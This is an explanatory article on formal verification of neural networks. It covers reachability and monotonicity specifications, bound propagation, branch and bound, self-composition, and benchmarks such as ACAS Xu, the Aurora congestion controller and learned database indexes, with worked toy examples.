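# Reachability, monotonicity and temporal specifications in neural network verification

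## What is a specification, and how is it checked?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a requirement on every input in a stated set. A *specification* is that requirement written precisely enough for a program to work with, and a *verifier* is the program that searches for the proof. Engineers want such proofs mostly when a network does a job inside a larger system, such as steering aircraft apart or setting how fast a computer sends data, and good behaviour on average is not enough.

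Three kinds of specification recur in work on neural network verification. A *reachability* specification bounds the outputs for a region of inputs. A *monotonicity* specification compares the outputs for two ordered inputs. A *temporal* specification constrains a sequence of decisions in which earlier outputs affect later inputs.

### The network as a function

In a feedforward network, numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out at the other, with no loops on the way. Mathematically it is a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the results:

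x_i = σ(W_i x_{i−1} + b_i)

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, which then stay fixed. The most common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, x). *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gives a toy network in which the input (1, 3) produces the weighted sums 18 and −3. The ReLUs turn these into 18 and 0, and a last weighted sum gives the output, 54.

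Without ReLUs, the network would be a single weighted sum, and its properties would be easy to prove. Each ReLU is either on or off, so a hundred of them allow up to 2^100 on/off patterns, each with its own linear formula. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every case as the networks grow.

Testing does not get around this, because each test covers only one input. For a network with 30 inputs, like the congestion controller below, trying just ten values of each would take 10^30 runs, or about 30 trillion years at a billion runs a second, and would still leave the gaps between those values unchecked. A verifier checks whole regions of inputs at once, and a finite number of regions can cover the whole input space. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound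 Trees*, identify this as the difference from testing, since single inputs never exhaust the space.

### Searching for a counterexample

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The specification holds if every input that meets the input condition produces an output that meets the output condition. Verifiers search for a *counterexample*, which is an input that meets the input condition but whose output violates the output condition. Such an input satisfies the negated specification. If the search establishes that no counterexample exists, this proves the specification.

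For their toy network, Amir and colleagues take the requirement that the output exceed 5 on every input. The verifier receives the negation, "the output is at most 5", and finds the input (0, −1), for which the output is 0. So the requirement is false, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. (In the field's jargon the answer is SAT, for "satisfiable". UNSAT means that no counterexample exists, so it is the good news.)

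To prove a specification, a verifier must rule out counterexamples in the whole region, not just fail to find one. A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false specification. It is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time; an incomplete verifier may answer "unknown". Proofs can be trusted only if the verifier is sound. For example, a program could attack the network for a minute and report "proved" whenever the attack failed. It would never reject a true specification, but it could report a false one as proved.

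Even a sound method's guarantee may not hold for the network that actually runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that verifiers reason about a network of exact real numbers, while the running network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of operations matters. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 as 1. They built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger, and these networks misled every verifier they tried. A malicious designer would have to build in this behaviour. In other networks, the difference in arithmetic probably matters only when the output is very close to the specified limit.

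Ordinary bugs are a more common worry, because a program can give wrong results even when the method it implements is sound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the latest report on the field's annual contest, lists incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. The counts range from one to 955, with the highest for an unfinished new tool that had a last-minute bug. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track with one such error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers created with the coding agent Claude Code, had none on record.

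### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

The basic tool for checking infinitely many inputs at once is *bound propagation*. The verifier starts from the lowest and highest permitted value of each input. It uses these to compute limits on every unit in the first layer, then uses those limits to compute limits on the second layer, and so on to the output. This single pass takes little computation and gives an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for those inputs. If the whole interval satisfies the specification, the network does too.

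The interval is usually too wide. One unit may reach its maximum only when another is near its minimum, but the simplest form of the method doesn't track such links, so it allows both extremes at once. Better versions carry linear formulas through the layers instead of numbers, which loses less information but still loses some. So when the interval crosses the limit, the violation may be real or a false alarm. Bound propagation on its own is therefore sound but incomplete, and *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, describes the result as a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove it.

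When the bounds are inconclusive, the standard remedy is *branch and bound*, which splits the problem into pieces that allow tighter bounds. The verifier can cut the input region in two, or it can pick a ReLU that might be on or off and treat the two cases separately. It then bounds each piece again, splits any it still can't prove, and checks candidate counterexamples by running the network on them. The process ends when every piece is proved or a counterexample is confirmed.

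*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this pairing as the design of most modern verifiers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that fixing a ReLU as "on" may not tighten the bounds if the bounding step treats each unit separately. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique that feeds the split back into the bounds. Some verifiers instead give the entire network to a constraint solver as a list of logical or arithmetic conditions, which is exact but slow on large networks.

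Completeness guarantees an answer only "given enough time", and that time can be very long because each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Checking the pieces in a better order helps only when the specification is false, since one counterexample ends the search, whereas a true specification needs a proof for every piece. Zhang and colleagues first check the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample and report speedups of up to 80 times over existing tools, with the clearest gains where the specification is false.

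### Aurora, a learned congestion controller

Congestion control decides how fast each computer on a network sends data. If the computers send too fast, queues fill up and the network delays or drops packets, but sending too slowly wastes capacity. A sender typically has no direct information about the link's capacity or who else is using it, and has to infer both from the acknowledgements it receives.

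Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small network called Aurora to do this. Aurora divides time into short intervals and computes three statistics for each:

- the *latency gradient*, the rate at which delay is rising or falling;
- the *latency ratio*, the mean delay in the interval divided by the lowest mean delay so far on that connection, so that 1 is the best value;
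- the *sending ratio*, packets sent divided by packets acknowledged, where 1 means that nothing went missing.

The input is 30 numbers, which are these statistics for the ten most recent intervals. The output is a single number a, which changes the sending rate. If a is positive, the new rate is the old one times (1 + 0.025a); if a is negative, it is the old one divided by (1 − 0.025a). An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5%. The network has two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and about 1,500 parameters in all.

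Aurora suits verification because it is tiny and its inputs have clear meanings. "No loss and close to minimum delay" translates directly into ranges for the three statistics, whereas nobody can write down which pixel values make a picture of a stop sign. Aurora's units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU, so they have no on and off states for a verifier to split on. The verifier can split the input region instead. This works well when the specification holds with some margin, but the splitting may never finish if the output only just touches the limit.

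A proof is useful because a network can earn a high average reward and still behave absurdly in rare states. Aurora's training reward was 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that, in certain excellent network conditions, Aurora could keep cutting its sending rate until it reached the minimum and then stay there.

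### The NN4SysBench classification

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *NN4SysBench*, collected six applications in which a network replaces a conventional component of a computer system, among them database indexes, job schedulers, video streaming and Aurora. They sorted the specifications into four types: reachability, monotonicity, probabilistic and temporal. A probabilistic specification requires the output condition to hold with at least a given probability, which suits components that may make occasional mistakes, such as a filter with a tolerated rate of false positives. None of the benchmark's requirements on Aurora is of that type, and it plays no further part. The other three look like this:

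| Type | What it constrains | Requirement on Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The output for every input in a region | In good network conditions, the sender does not lower its rate |
| Monotonicity | The outputs for two ordered inputs | In better conditions, the sender raises its rate by the same amount or more |
| Temporal | A sequence of decisions | After conditions turn from bad to good, the sender eventually raises its rate |

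The reachability requirement fits the verification problem described above because it involves one network, one region and one condition on the output. The other two requirements do not fit, because monotonicity involves two runs of the same network and the temporal requirement involves a sequence of decisions in which each new rate affects the next statistics. According to Ladner and colleagues, until this year the competition's standard file format could not express a property of several networks, or of several applications of one network. People who wanted to check such properties had to rebuild the network first.

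### Where specifications come from

It is usually wrong for a sender to slow down in good conditions, but a controller that did so briefly to remeasure the minimum delay would violate the reachability requirement without harming anyone. Lin and colleagues describe their specifications as subjective, and many of them as "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". They also retrained the networks themselves, so a violation in the benchmark does not show that the original system is unsafe.

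Experts write most specifications, based on what they believe is correct behaviour. These specifications tend to be cautious and narrow. For example, one for Aurora applies only when the latency gradient is within 0.01 of zero, the latency ratio is at most 1.01 and the sending ratio is exactly 1, conditions that real connections seldom meet.

Chaudhary and colleagues drew specifications from another source, the older algorithms that networks replace. Their program takes logs of two established congestion controllers, BBR and Cubic, looks for regions of input where both avoid some response, and turns these into specifications. These specifications cover 74% to 97% of the logged behaviour, compared with at most 7% for the expert-written rules. Those rules were temporal, and the team had to reduce them to single steps for the comparison.

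However, a specification can cover many inputs and still be unreasonable. For Aurora, the program produced one specification, which requires the change in rate to be nonzero throughout a broad region. Taken literally, this is much stronger than it looks. Aurora's output varies continuously, so to avoid zero everywhere in a connected region, it would have to raise the rate throughout or lower it throughout. The region includes both loss-free intervals and intervals with 17 packets sent for each one acknowledged, and no sensible controller would change the rate in the same direction in both. Chaudhary and colleagues present such specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, which is clearly the right way to read this one.

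A third source of specifications is recorded data. In *AutoSpec*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024) fit a decision tree to recorded inputs and correct outputs, then turn each leaf into a specification that inputs in a given box must produce outputs in a given range. For predicting network throughput from its last four values, the expert-written rules applied to about 41% of the recorded cases and agreed with 90% of those. The generated rules applied to practically all cases and agreed with 72%. The generated rules score much higher on the paper's combined measure, but the choice is less obvious for verification, because a network that provably obeyed them would differ from the recorded correct output in more than a quarter of the cases.

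## What does a reachability specification guarantee?

A reachability specification consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of outputs. A network f meets it if every input in X gives an output in Y:

for all x: if x ∈ X, then f(x) ∈ Y

X is usually a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each input. For Aurora, "good conditions" means a narrow range for each of the three statistics in each of the ten intervals, so X is a box in 30 dimensions. Y is every number from 0 up, because those outputs do not lower the rate. Lin and colleagues also require that the sender not raise its rate in bad conditions. For this second requirement, Y is every number from 0 down.

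A proof that a network maps every input in X to an output in Y also holds for any subset of X and any superset of Y. Every network satisfies the specification if X is empty or if Y contains every possible output. So "proved" means little unless the reader knows both sets.

This definition fixes Y, but engineers sometimes want a limit that varies with the input. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the task is to check whether the output of a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a linear formula, Ax + b. The competition's older file format could not express this requirement, so the benchmark's designers added connections that carry the inputs to the end of the network and a final layer that computes the linear relation. The requirement then becomes a fixed limit on the enlarged network's output. The same method works for any requirement on a single run,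 provided that the verifier can handle the extra computation.

### Three meanings of "reachability"

The literature uses the same word for two other things, a set and a yes-or-no question.

The *reachable set* is f(X), the set of all outputs that the network produces for inputs in X. The specification holds exactly when f(X) lies inside Y. For a ReLU network, f(X) is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, so a program can compute it exactly, but there may be too many pieces for this to be practical. Most tools instead compute a simpler shape that contains f(X). CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are like boxes with sides that may slant. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can compute either the exact set or a larger one that contains it. If the specification fails, NNV's exact method can return the complete set of counterexamples instead of just one.

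A shape that contains f(X) can prove a specification but, like interval bounds, can't refute one, whereas sampled outputs can refute a specification but can't prove one. SobolBox, one of the competition's tools, still answers "holds" based on samples and a search for extreme outputs, and its maker describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. All 115 that it gave on the aircraft benchmark below were right, but the organisers penalised two of its answers on a benchmark of image generators.

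The *reachability problem* is the yes-or-no question. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, define it as follows: given a network, an input condition and an output condition, is there an input that meets the first and whose output meets the second? This asks about some input, whereas the specification is about every input. The search for a counterexample is this problem with the *forbidden* outputs, those outside Y, as the output condition. (If Y is an interval, the forbidden outputs lie in two separate regions, one below it and one above, and the verifier has to rule out both.)

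This makes "reachable" ambiguous. Sälzer and Lange describe the outputs in question as "valid", which suggests that reaching them is desirable, but in safety work a reachable output usually means that the verifier has found a counterexample. They also distinguish this problem from reachability in ordinary software, where the question is how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. A feedforward network always takes the same number of steps, one per layer, and an output is unreachable if it lies outside the range of continuous values that the network can cover in those steps.

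### Local robustness as a special case

Much of the field's work concerns image classifiers and a property called *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input must not change the answer. Take an image x₀ with the correct label k, and a limit ε on how far each pixel value may move:

- X is every image whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of x₀;
- Y is every output in which class k scores higher than each other class.

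So local robustness is a reachability specification whose X is a small box around one example. The general definition of reachability is wider, though Lin and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, at least for vision models. Aurora's box, for instance, does not surround any recorded example, and its Y does not involve labels.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the box has 3,072 dimensions and the verifier must rule out nine wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues report on one network that labels 83.5% of the test images correctly. When each pixel value could move by up to 2/255 of its range, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for 66.0% of the images and ran out of time on 6.6%. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and the proof succeeded for 35.5%. Each proof covers only the box around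 a single test image. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all these boxes, so the percentages are only a statistical guide for it.

In other cases the choice of X is harder to defend. The safeNLP benchmark for text classifiers starts with a sentence, generates rewordings that keep its meaning, converts each version into 30 numbers and takes X to be the smallest box that contains them all. Of its 1,080 specifications, 418 hold and 662 fail. A counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could type, so a specification can fail even if the classifier gets every real rewording right.

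### A worked example

Consider a toy congestion controller with one input, c, which scores network conditions from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Its output changes the sending rate in the same way as Aurora's:

g(c) = ReLU(c − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(c − 0.9)

In good conditions, when c is between 0.8 and 1, the output must be at least 0.2, which raises the rate by at least 0.5%. So X = [0.8, 1] and Y = [0.2, ∞).

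Interval bounds pass through the network one unit at a time:

1. c − 0.5 lies in [0.3, 0.5]. This is positive throughout, so the first ReLU also gives [0.3, 0.5].
2. c − 0.9 lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so the second ReLU gives [0, 0.1]. Doubling this gives [0, 0.2].
3. The smallest possible difference is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the largest is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The result, [0.1, 0.5], extends below 0.2, so the check is inconclusive. The lower bound of 0.1 combines the first unit's value at c = 0.8 with the second unit's value at c = 1, and no single c produces both.

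The verifier now splits X at c = 0.9, where the second ReLU switches on:

| Piece of X | First ReLU | Twice the second ReLU | Bounds on g | Exact range of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.8, 0.9] | [0.3, 0.4] | 0 | [0.3, 0.4] | [0.3, 0.4] |
| [0.9, 1] | [0.4, 0.5] | [0, 0.2] | [0.2, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.4] |

Neither interval goes below 0.2, and the two pieces cover all of X, so this proves the specification. To get the exact ranges, we can use the formula for each piece. Below 0.9, g(c) = c − 0.5, which rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Above 0.9, g(c) = 1.3 − c, which falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The reachable set is therefore [0.3, 0.4], and the answer to the reachability problem "is there a c in X with g(c) < 0.2?" is no.

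The proof only just succeeds, even though the true minimum is 0.1 above the limit. If the requirement were g(c) ≥ 0.3, which is also true, interval bounds with input splitting would never prove it. On the last piece, from 1 − w to 1, the lower bound is 0.3 − w, which is below 0.3 for every width w > 0.

Linear bounds settle the same question without any split. On X, ReLU(c − 0.9) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end values, which is 0.5(c − 0.8). Hence

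g(c) ≥ (c − 0.5) − 2 × 0.5(c − 0.8) = 0.3

The c's cancel because the formulas preserve the link between the two units, which plain intervals lose. The upper limit requires a line that never rises above ReLU(c − 0.9), and any line α(c − 0.9) with a slope α between 0 and 1 works. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give an upper limit of 0.5, while a slope of 0.5 gives the exact limit, 0.4. The α in α,β-CROWN refers to the search for good slopes.

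### ACAS Xu

The best-known reachability specifications concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark version has 45 small ReLU networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

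The benchmark has ten properties, which come from the 2017 paper that introduced an early verifier, Reluplex. The first two have the same X:

- the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 km);
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second;
- the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second;
- the two angles can have any value.

When the intruder is distant and far slower, Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, and Property 2 requires that this score not be the highest of the five.

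The competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for 186 problems in total. When the properties were new, some of these problems took days and some runs never finished. This year, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47. Judging by the order of the results list, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, while property 2 fails on 39 of them.

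So 39 networks provably satisfy property 1, yet each has an input *in the same region* for which "clear of conflict" gets the worst score. This is possible because property 1 puts an absolute limit on one score, whereas the advisory depends on how the scores compare. Property 2 does compare them, but it is weak, because a network can satisfy it by ranking "clear of conflict" second to last and advising a turn. Requiring "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score would match the actual decision, and at least those 39 networks would fail that requirement.

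A failing verdict does not indicate how common the counterexamples are. Here they are probably not very rare, since SobolBox, which relies on sampling and optimisation, found them in 42 of the 47 failing cases.

### The learned database index

For ACAS Xu, one pair of sets expresses a whole property, whereas a learned database index needs about 150,000 pairs to express a property that can be stated in words as a single rule.

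A database keeps its records sorted by key, and an index gives the position of the record with a given key. A learned index replaces the usual lookup structure with a network that predicts the position. The prediction is approximate, so the database then searches nearby positions. That search works only if the error has a known limit, ε. The specification therefore requires the predicted position to be within ε of the true one for every possible key.

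This includes keys that are not in the database. Someone may look up a key that doesn't exist, and its true position is then between the two existing keys on either side of it. There can be infinitely many such keys, and the training data contains none of them. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, cover them by cutting the range of keys at every existing key. If u and v are neighbouring keys, at positions p and p + 1, the entry for the gap between them is:

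if u ≤ key ≤ v, then p − ε ≤ f(key) ≤ p + 1 + ε

With ε = 1,000, the limit in their tests, any key between the 40,000th and the 40,001st must get a prediction between 39,000 and 41,001. An existing key belongs to the gaps on both sides of it and must satisfy both entries, so its prediction can be off by at most ε. The prediction for a missing key can be off by up to ε + 1.

The number of entries follows from this construction. The correct position goes up by one at each key, so the permitted outputs change there too, and a database of 150,000 keys has 149,999 gaps. A single entry for all keys would be useless, since its Y would have to contain every position in the database. Entries that span many gaps are possible, but they are stricter than the rule. An entry that spans 100 gaps can allow only predictions that are acceptable everywhere in it, which leaves a range of 1,900 positions instead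 of 2,001. This would cut the count to about 1,500, at the price of rejecting some networks that obey the rule. (Lin and colleagues suggest another saving, which is to bound the error at the existing keys only and add a monotonicity specification.)

A verifier can handle many entries when each is easy. For example, α,β-CROWN proved all 194 of the competition's problems on networks for computer systems, including the learned index.

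A key that violates the specification is also useful for training. Wei and colleagues' system, Ouroboros, adds the key and its correct position to the training data and retrains the network, repeating this until the network passes. For an index of 145,000 keys, this took four hours. Adding a penalty for violations to the training objective instead had not produced a passing network after 24 hours.

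They did the same for a network that sorts memory objects into five classes by how long a program will need them, requiring that the prediction be at most one class off. Before this training, the network was right on 86.0% of ordinary test data but on only 23.2% of the counterexamples that the verifier had collected. Afterwards, it was right on 87.6% and 100%. The 23.2% is low partly because the counterexamples are all inputs on which some version of the network had failed. Still, the 86.0% accuracy on ordinary test data did not show where these failures were.

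### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only inputs in X. The toy controller g outputs 0.1 at c = 0.6 and 0 at c = 0.5, both below the required 0.2, but neither violates the specification because both inputs are outside X. In ACAS Xu, the region shared by properties 1 and 2 makes up about 0.02% of the volume of the networks' input range. Volume is not probability, but the figure shows roughly how little a single property covers. A proof for this region does not cover nearby intruders, which the system exists to handle. Other properties in the set cover some close encounters, again in small regions.

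X can also contain more inputs than it should. Aurora's box treats its 30 inputs as independent, so it includes histories that a real connection would hardly ever produce, such as a delay that rises within every interval while the mean delay stays at its lowest value throughout. It does no harm for a proof to cover these histories too, but a counterexample among them refutes the specification without revealing a practical fault, so somebody has to check whether a counterexample is realistic.

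The specification allows any output within Y. The output of g is 0.4 at c = 0.9 but 0.3 at c = 1, so it raises the rate less in perfect conditions than in slightly worse ones. The specification permits this because it constrains each output separately, not the relation between outputs. The learned index also shows that meeting a limit does not ensure good performance. The verified network that Wei and colleagues measured was wrong by 245 positions on average and 906 at most, within the limit of 1,000. An older design of about the same size, a hierarchy of simple models, was never wrong by more than eight positions.

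A network can satisfy a reachability specification even if it ignores its input. One that always outputs 0.3 meets the requirement on g. One that always outputs 0 never changes the rate, so it meets both of Aurora's requirements, which are not to lower the rate in good conditions and not to raise it in bad ones. In general, some constant network satisfies a list of reachability specifications whenever one output belongs to every Y on the list. The index entries rule this out, because a prediction near the start of the database is wrong for keys near the end. Only specifications that require incompatible outputs in different regions force a network to respond to its input.

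Finally, the specification covers a single decision, not its consequences. If g keeps its output at 0.2 or more while conditions are good, the sending rate doubles within 139 intervals. Well before that, the sender may exceed the link's capacity, and the resulting delay and loss will move the next inputs outside X, where the specification no longer applies. Likewise, the ACAS Xu properties concern single advisories and don't guarantee that a series of them will keep two aircraft apart. Aurora can also meet its requirement never to lower the rate in good conditions and still perform badly. For example, if it outputs 0 at every step, a sender at its minimum rate stays there even on an empty link.

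## What does a monotonicity specification ask?

A monotonicity specification compares two runs of one network. It consists of a region X, a set S of chosen inputs and one chosen output j. A network f meets it if raising the chosen inputs, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the chosen output:

for all x, x′ ∈ X: if x′_i ≥ x_i for every i in S, and x′_i = x_i for every other i, then f(x′)_j ≥ f(x)_j

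The last inequality is not strict, so the output may stay the same. If the output should fall as the input rises, the designer reverses that inequality or flips the sign of the input. Aurora needs one of these changes because lower values are better for all three of its statistics. Under Lin and colleagues' monotonicity requirement for Aurora, one history of network conditions is better than another if none of its 30 values is higher than the corresponding value in the other.

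The toy controller from the reachability section, g(c) = ReLU(c − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(c − 0.9), needs no flip, because its score c rises as conditions improve. It met its reachability specification on [0.8, 1] but fails the monotonicity specification there, because the output falls from g(0.9) = 0.4 to g(1) = 0.3. Comparing the two ends of the region would miss this, since both give 0.3. If a tester drew pairs of scores at random from [0, 1], only 2% of the pairs would show the higher score getting the lower output.

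The definition does not limit the output values. Adding 1,000 to every output of a monotone network leaves it monotone. A congestion controller that raised its rate by the largest possible amount at every step, regardless of delay or loss, would also be monotone.

### Choosing the inputs and the region

The set S may contain a single input or all of them. Lin and colleagues define monotonicity over all inputs jointly, which means the condition applies to any pair in which no input of x′ is lower than the same input of x. This includes every pair in which only one input rises, so a network that is monotone in all inputs jointly is also monotone in each one.

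On a box, the converse also holds. To get from (0, 0) to (1, 1), we can raise the first input and then the second, passing through (1, 0). Every intermediate point is in the box, so if no single step lowers the output, the whole move doesn't either. This argument can fail on other regions. Suppose X contains only the points with two equal inputs, (a, a). No two of these points differ in just one input, so every network is monotone in each input separately, even f(a, b) = −a, whose output decreases as a increases. Similar gaps can also arise in practice, because the statistics of a real connection are linked and two histories that differ in a single value may not both be possible.

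If one history has less delay and the other has less loss, the two are not ordered, and the specification places no condition on their outputs. With 30 values in each history, most pairs are unordered. If each value is equally likely to be higher in either history, independently of the rest, the chance that two random histories are ordered is 1 in 2^29, or about 1 in 537 million. Testers therefore have to construct ordered pairs deliberately to check Aurora for monotonicity.

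Whether a specification over all the inputs is reasonable depends on the application. Suppose delay is low in the latest interval but was high in the previous nine. Congestion is clearing, so the controller has good reason to speed up. If delay had been low throughout, the history would count as better under the definition, so the controller would have to speed up by at least as much. A controller that responds to improvement might well speed up less in that case, which is not obviously a fault. A designer who wants to allow this can restrict S to the most recent interval.

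The region X matters as much as S. A *global* specification covers the network's whole input range, while a *local* one covers the surroundings of a known data point. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, argue for global specifications because a deployed network will very likely receive inputs far from any known example. Local specifications are easier to find in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe one of the competition's benchmarks, which contains networks that predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. Its monotonicity specifications cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a point in the test data.

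A local specification can compare every ordered pair of inputs in a small box, or it can compare one fixed input x₀ with every other input in the box. The second version, called *anchored*, is weaker. For g on [0.8, 1] with x₀ = 0.8, every score gives an output of at least g(0.8) = 0.3, so g passes the anchored check even though it decreases between 0.9 and 1. The anchored version is also a reachability specification, because we can compute f(x₀) in advance and define the allowed outputs as those greater than or equal to it.

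### Why one run cannot violate it

Running the network once can confirm a reachability counterexample, but showing that a network violates a monotonicity specification takes at least two runs. If input x produces output y, a network that always outputs y would have given the same result, and that network is monotone. A log of a congestion controller's decisions could therefore look sensible line by line and still contain a violation, which someone would find only by comparing two lines whose inputs were ordered.

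Properties like this, which relate several runs of a system to one another, are called *hyperproperties*. Boetius and Leue give global robustness as another example. A single misclassified variant of an image refutes local robustness, because the correct label is known. Global robustness concerns arbitrary inputs with no known label, so a violation consists of two nearby inputs whose outputs differ too much.

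The standard way to check a hyperproperty is *self-composition*, which means running copies of the system side by side and treating them as one larger system. For monotonicity, two copies are enough. They form a new function,

D(x, x′) = f(x′)_j − f(x)_j

and f is monotone if D is never negative on an ordered pair. This is a condition on a single run of the larger system. An existing verifier can therefore search for a counterexample in the usual way, provided that the user can express the order between x and x′.

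### Checking a cardinality estimator

When a database receives a complicated query, it has to decide in which order to combine the tables. A good order depends on how many rows each part of the query will return, which is called its cardinality. *Learned cardinality estimation* uses a network to predict cardinality. He, Wei and colleagues (2022) built monotonicity specifications for such a network in *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, the first version of the benchmark.

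If one query selects all rows with a year below 2015 and another differs only in having a limit of 2020, every row that the first returns also satisfies the second. The wider query therefore can't return fewer rows, so its estimated row count should not be lower. He and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't require the true counts. By contrast, a reachability specification that keeps each estimate close to the truth needs the true count for every query it covers.

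The estimator takes 154 numbers. Most are flags that show which tables, columns and comparison operators the query uses, and the limit on the year is a value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The check has four steps:

1. **Duplicate the network.** Two copies with identical weights go side by side into one model with 308 inputs. The first 154 numbers feed one copy and the rest feed the other. Lin and colleagues call the result a *dual-model*.
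2. **Constrain the inputs.** The two queries agree in everything but the year. The limit is below 2015 in query q₁ and above 2015 in query q₂.
3. **Subtract the outputs.** A final unit computes F(q₂) − F(q₁), where F is the estimator.
4. **Search for a negative difference.** If the verifier proves that there is none, the specification holds for these pairs. If it finds one, the 308 numbers describe two queries, and running the original network on each will confirm the fault.

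The same construction for Aurora has 60 inputs, 30 for each history.

The direction of the comparison is easy to get wrong. In He and colleagues' list of properties, the inequality is the wrong way round for its accompanying example. Their dual-model example has the right direction but requires a strictly higher estimate for the wider query, which is too strong if the table has no rows between the two years. Lin and colleagues' later version allows equal estimates.

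He and colleagues generated 64,864 specifications of this type and ran α,β-CROWN on two sizes of estimator. For each size, the verifier proved no more than half of the monotonicity specifications, but it proved an even smaller proportion of their other specifications, such as the requirement that an estimate must not be negative or exceed the size of the table.

The cut at 2015 keeps the permitted inputs in a box, since each limit has its own range. However, it covers only pairs on either side of 2015, so a network could give a lower estimate for "below 2010" than for "below 2005" and still pass. For an input that takes only whole values, a cut between each pair of neighbouring years separates any two different years, so n possible years need n − 1 checks. For a continuous input, no finite number of cuts is enough, because two values can always lie between neighbouring cuts.

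Boetius and Leue solve this by adding a small layer in front of the two copies. The layer takes any two numbers a and b from the permitted range and sends the smaller to one copy and the larger to the other. It needs only one ReLU, r = ReLU(a − b), because the larger number is b + r and the smaller is a − r. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.2, r is 0.5, so the larger is 0.7 and the smaller is 0.2. The layer can produce every ordered pair and no others, so it expresses the order exactly even if the verifier accepts only boxes.

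Both copies of the network must receive the same values for the remaining inputs, but in Boetius and Leue's printed example these values may differ. Taken literally, the example forces two inputs that agree in the chosen value to have equal outputs even if they differ elsewhere, because the condition applies in both directions. Only a network that ignored every other input could satisfy this specification.

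### Bounding the two copies together

A verifier can fail to prove monotonicity even with a correct dual-model. For example, the network f(c) = c is increasing on [0, 1]. Each copy's output lies in [0, 1], so bounding the copies separately gives [−1, 1] for the difference f(c′) − f(c). The lower limit requires c = 1 and c′ = 0, which violates the constraint c ≤ c′, but the separate bounds don't include that constraint.

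Splitting the range doesn't rescue the method. With [0, 1] cut into quarters, there are ten ways to place c and c′ so that c′ is in the same quarter as c or a higher one:

- In six of them, c′ is in a higher quarter, and the bounds prove that the difference is not negative.
- In the other four, c and c′ share a quarter, and the bounds are [−0.25, 0.25].

Cutting into eighths leaves eight unproved cases with bounds of ±0.125, and finer cuts still leave unproved cases. This happens because the difference is exactly 0 when c′ = c. That is true of every network, so a monotonicity specification never has any margin there, however steeply the output rises.

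The remedy is to write the larger input as c′ = c + d, with d ≥ 0 and c + d ≤ 1. If the verifier carries formulas in c and d through both copies, the subtraction gives

(c + d) − c = d

The c's cancel, and the difference is exactly d, which is never negative. The proof needs no splitting.

ReLUs prevent some of this cancellation. Let f(c) = ReLU(c − 0.5), again on [0, 1]. As in the reachability section, the verifier replaces each ReLU with straight lines. It needs an upper line for the copy with the smaller input and a lower line for the other copy. The upper line is 0.5c, and the best lower line is 0.5(c + d) − 0.25. Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives 0.5d − 0.25, which is −0.25 at d = 0, although the true difference is 0. Splitting the interval into smaller pieces reduces the error but does not remove it unless a cut falls exactly on 0.5, where the ReLU switches on.

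Splitting on the state of the ReLUs works here:

| ReLU for c | ReLU for c′ | f(c′) − f(c) |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | c′ − 0.5, which is at least 0 |
| on | on | d, which is at least 0 |
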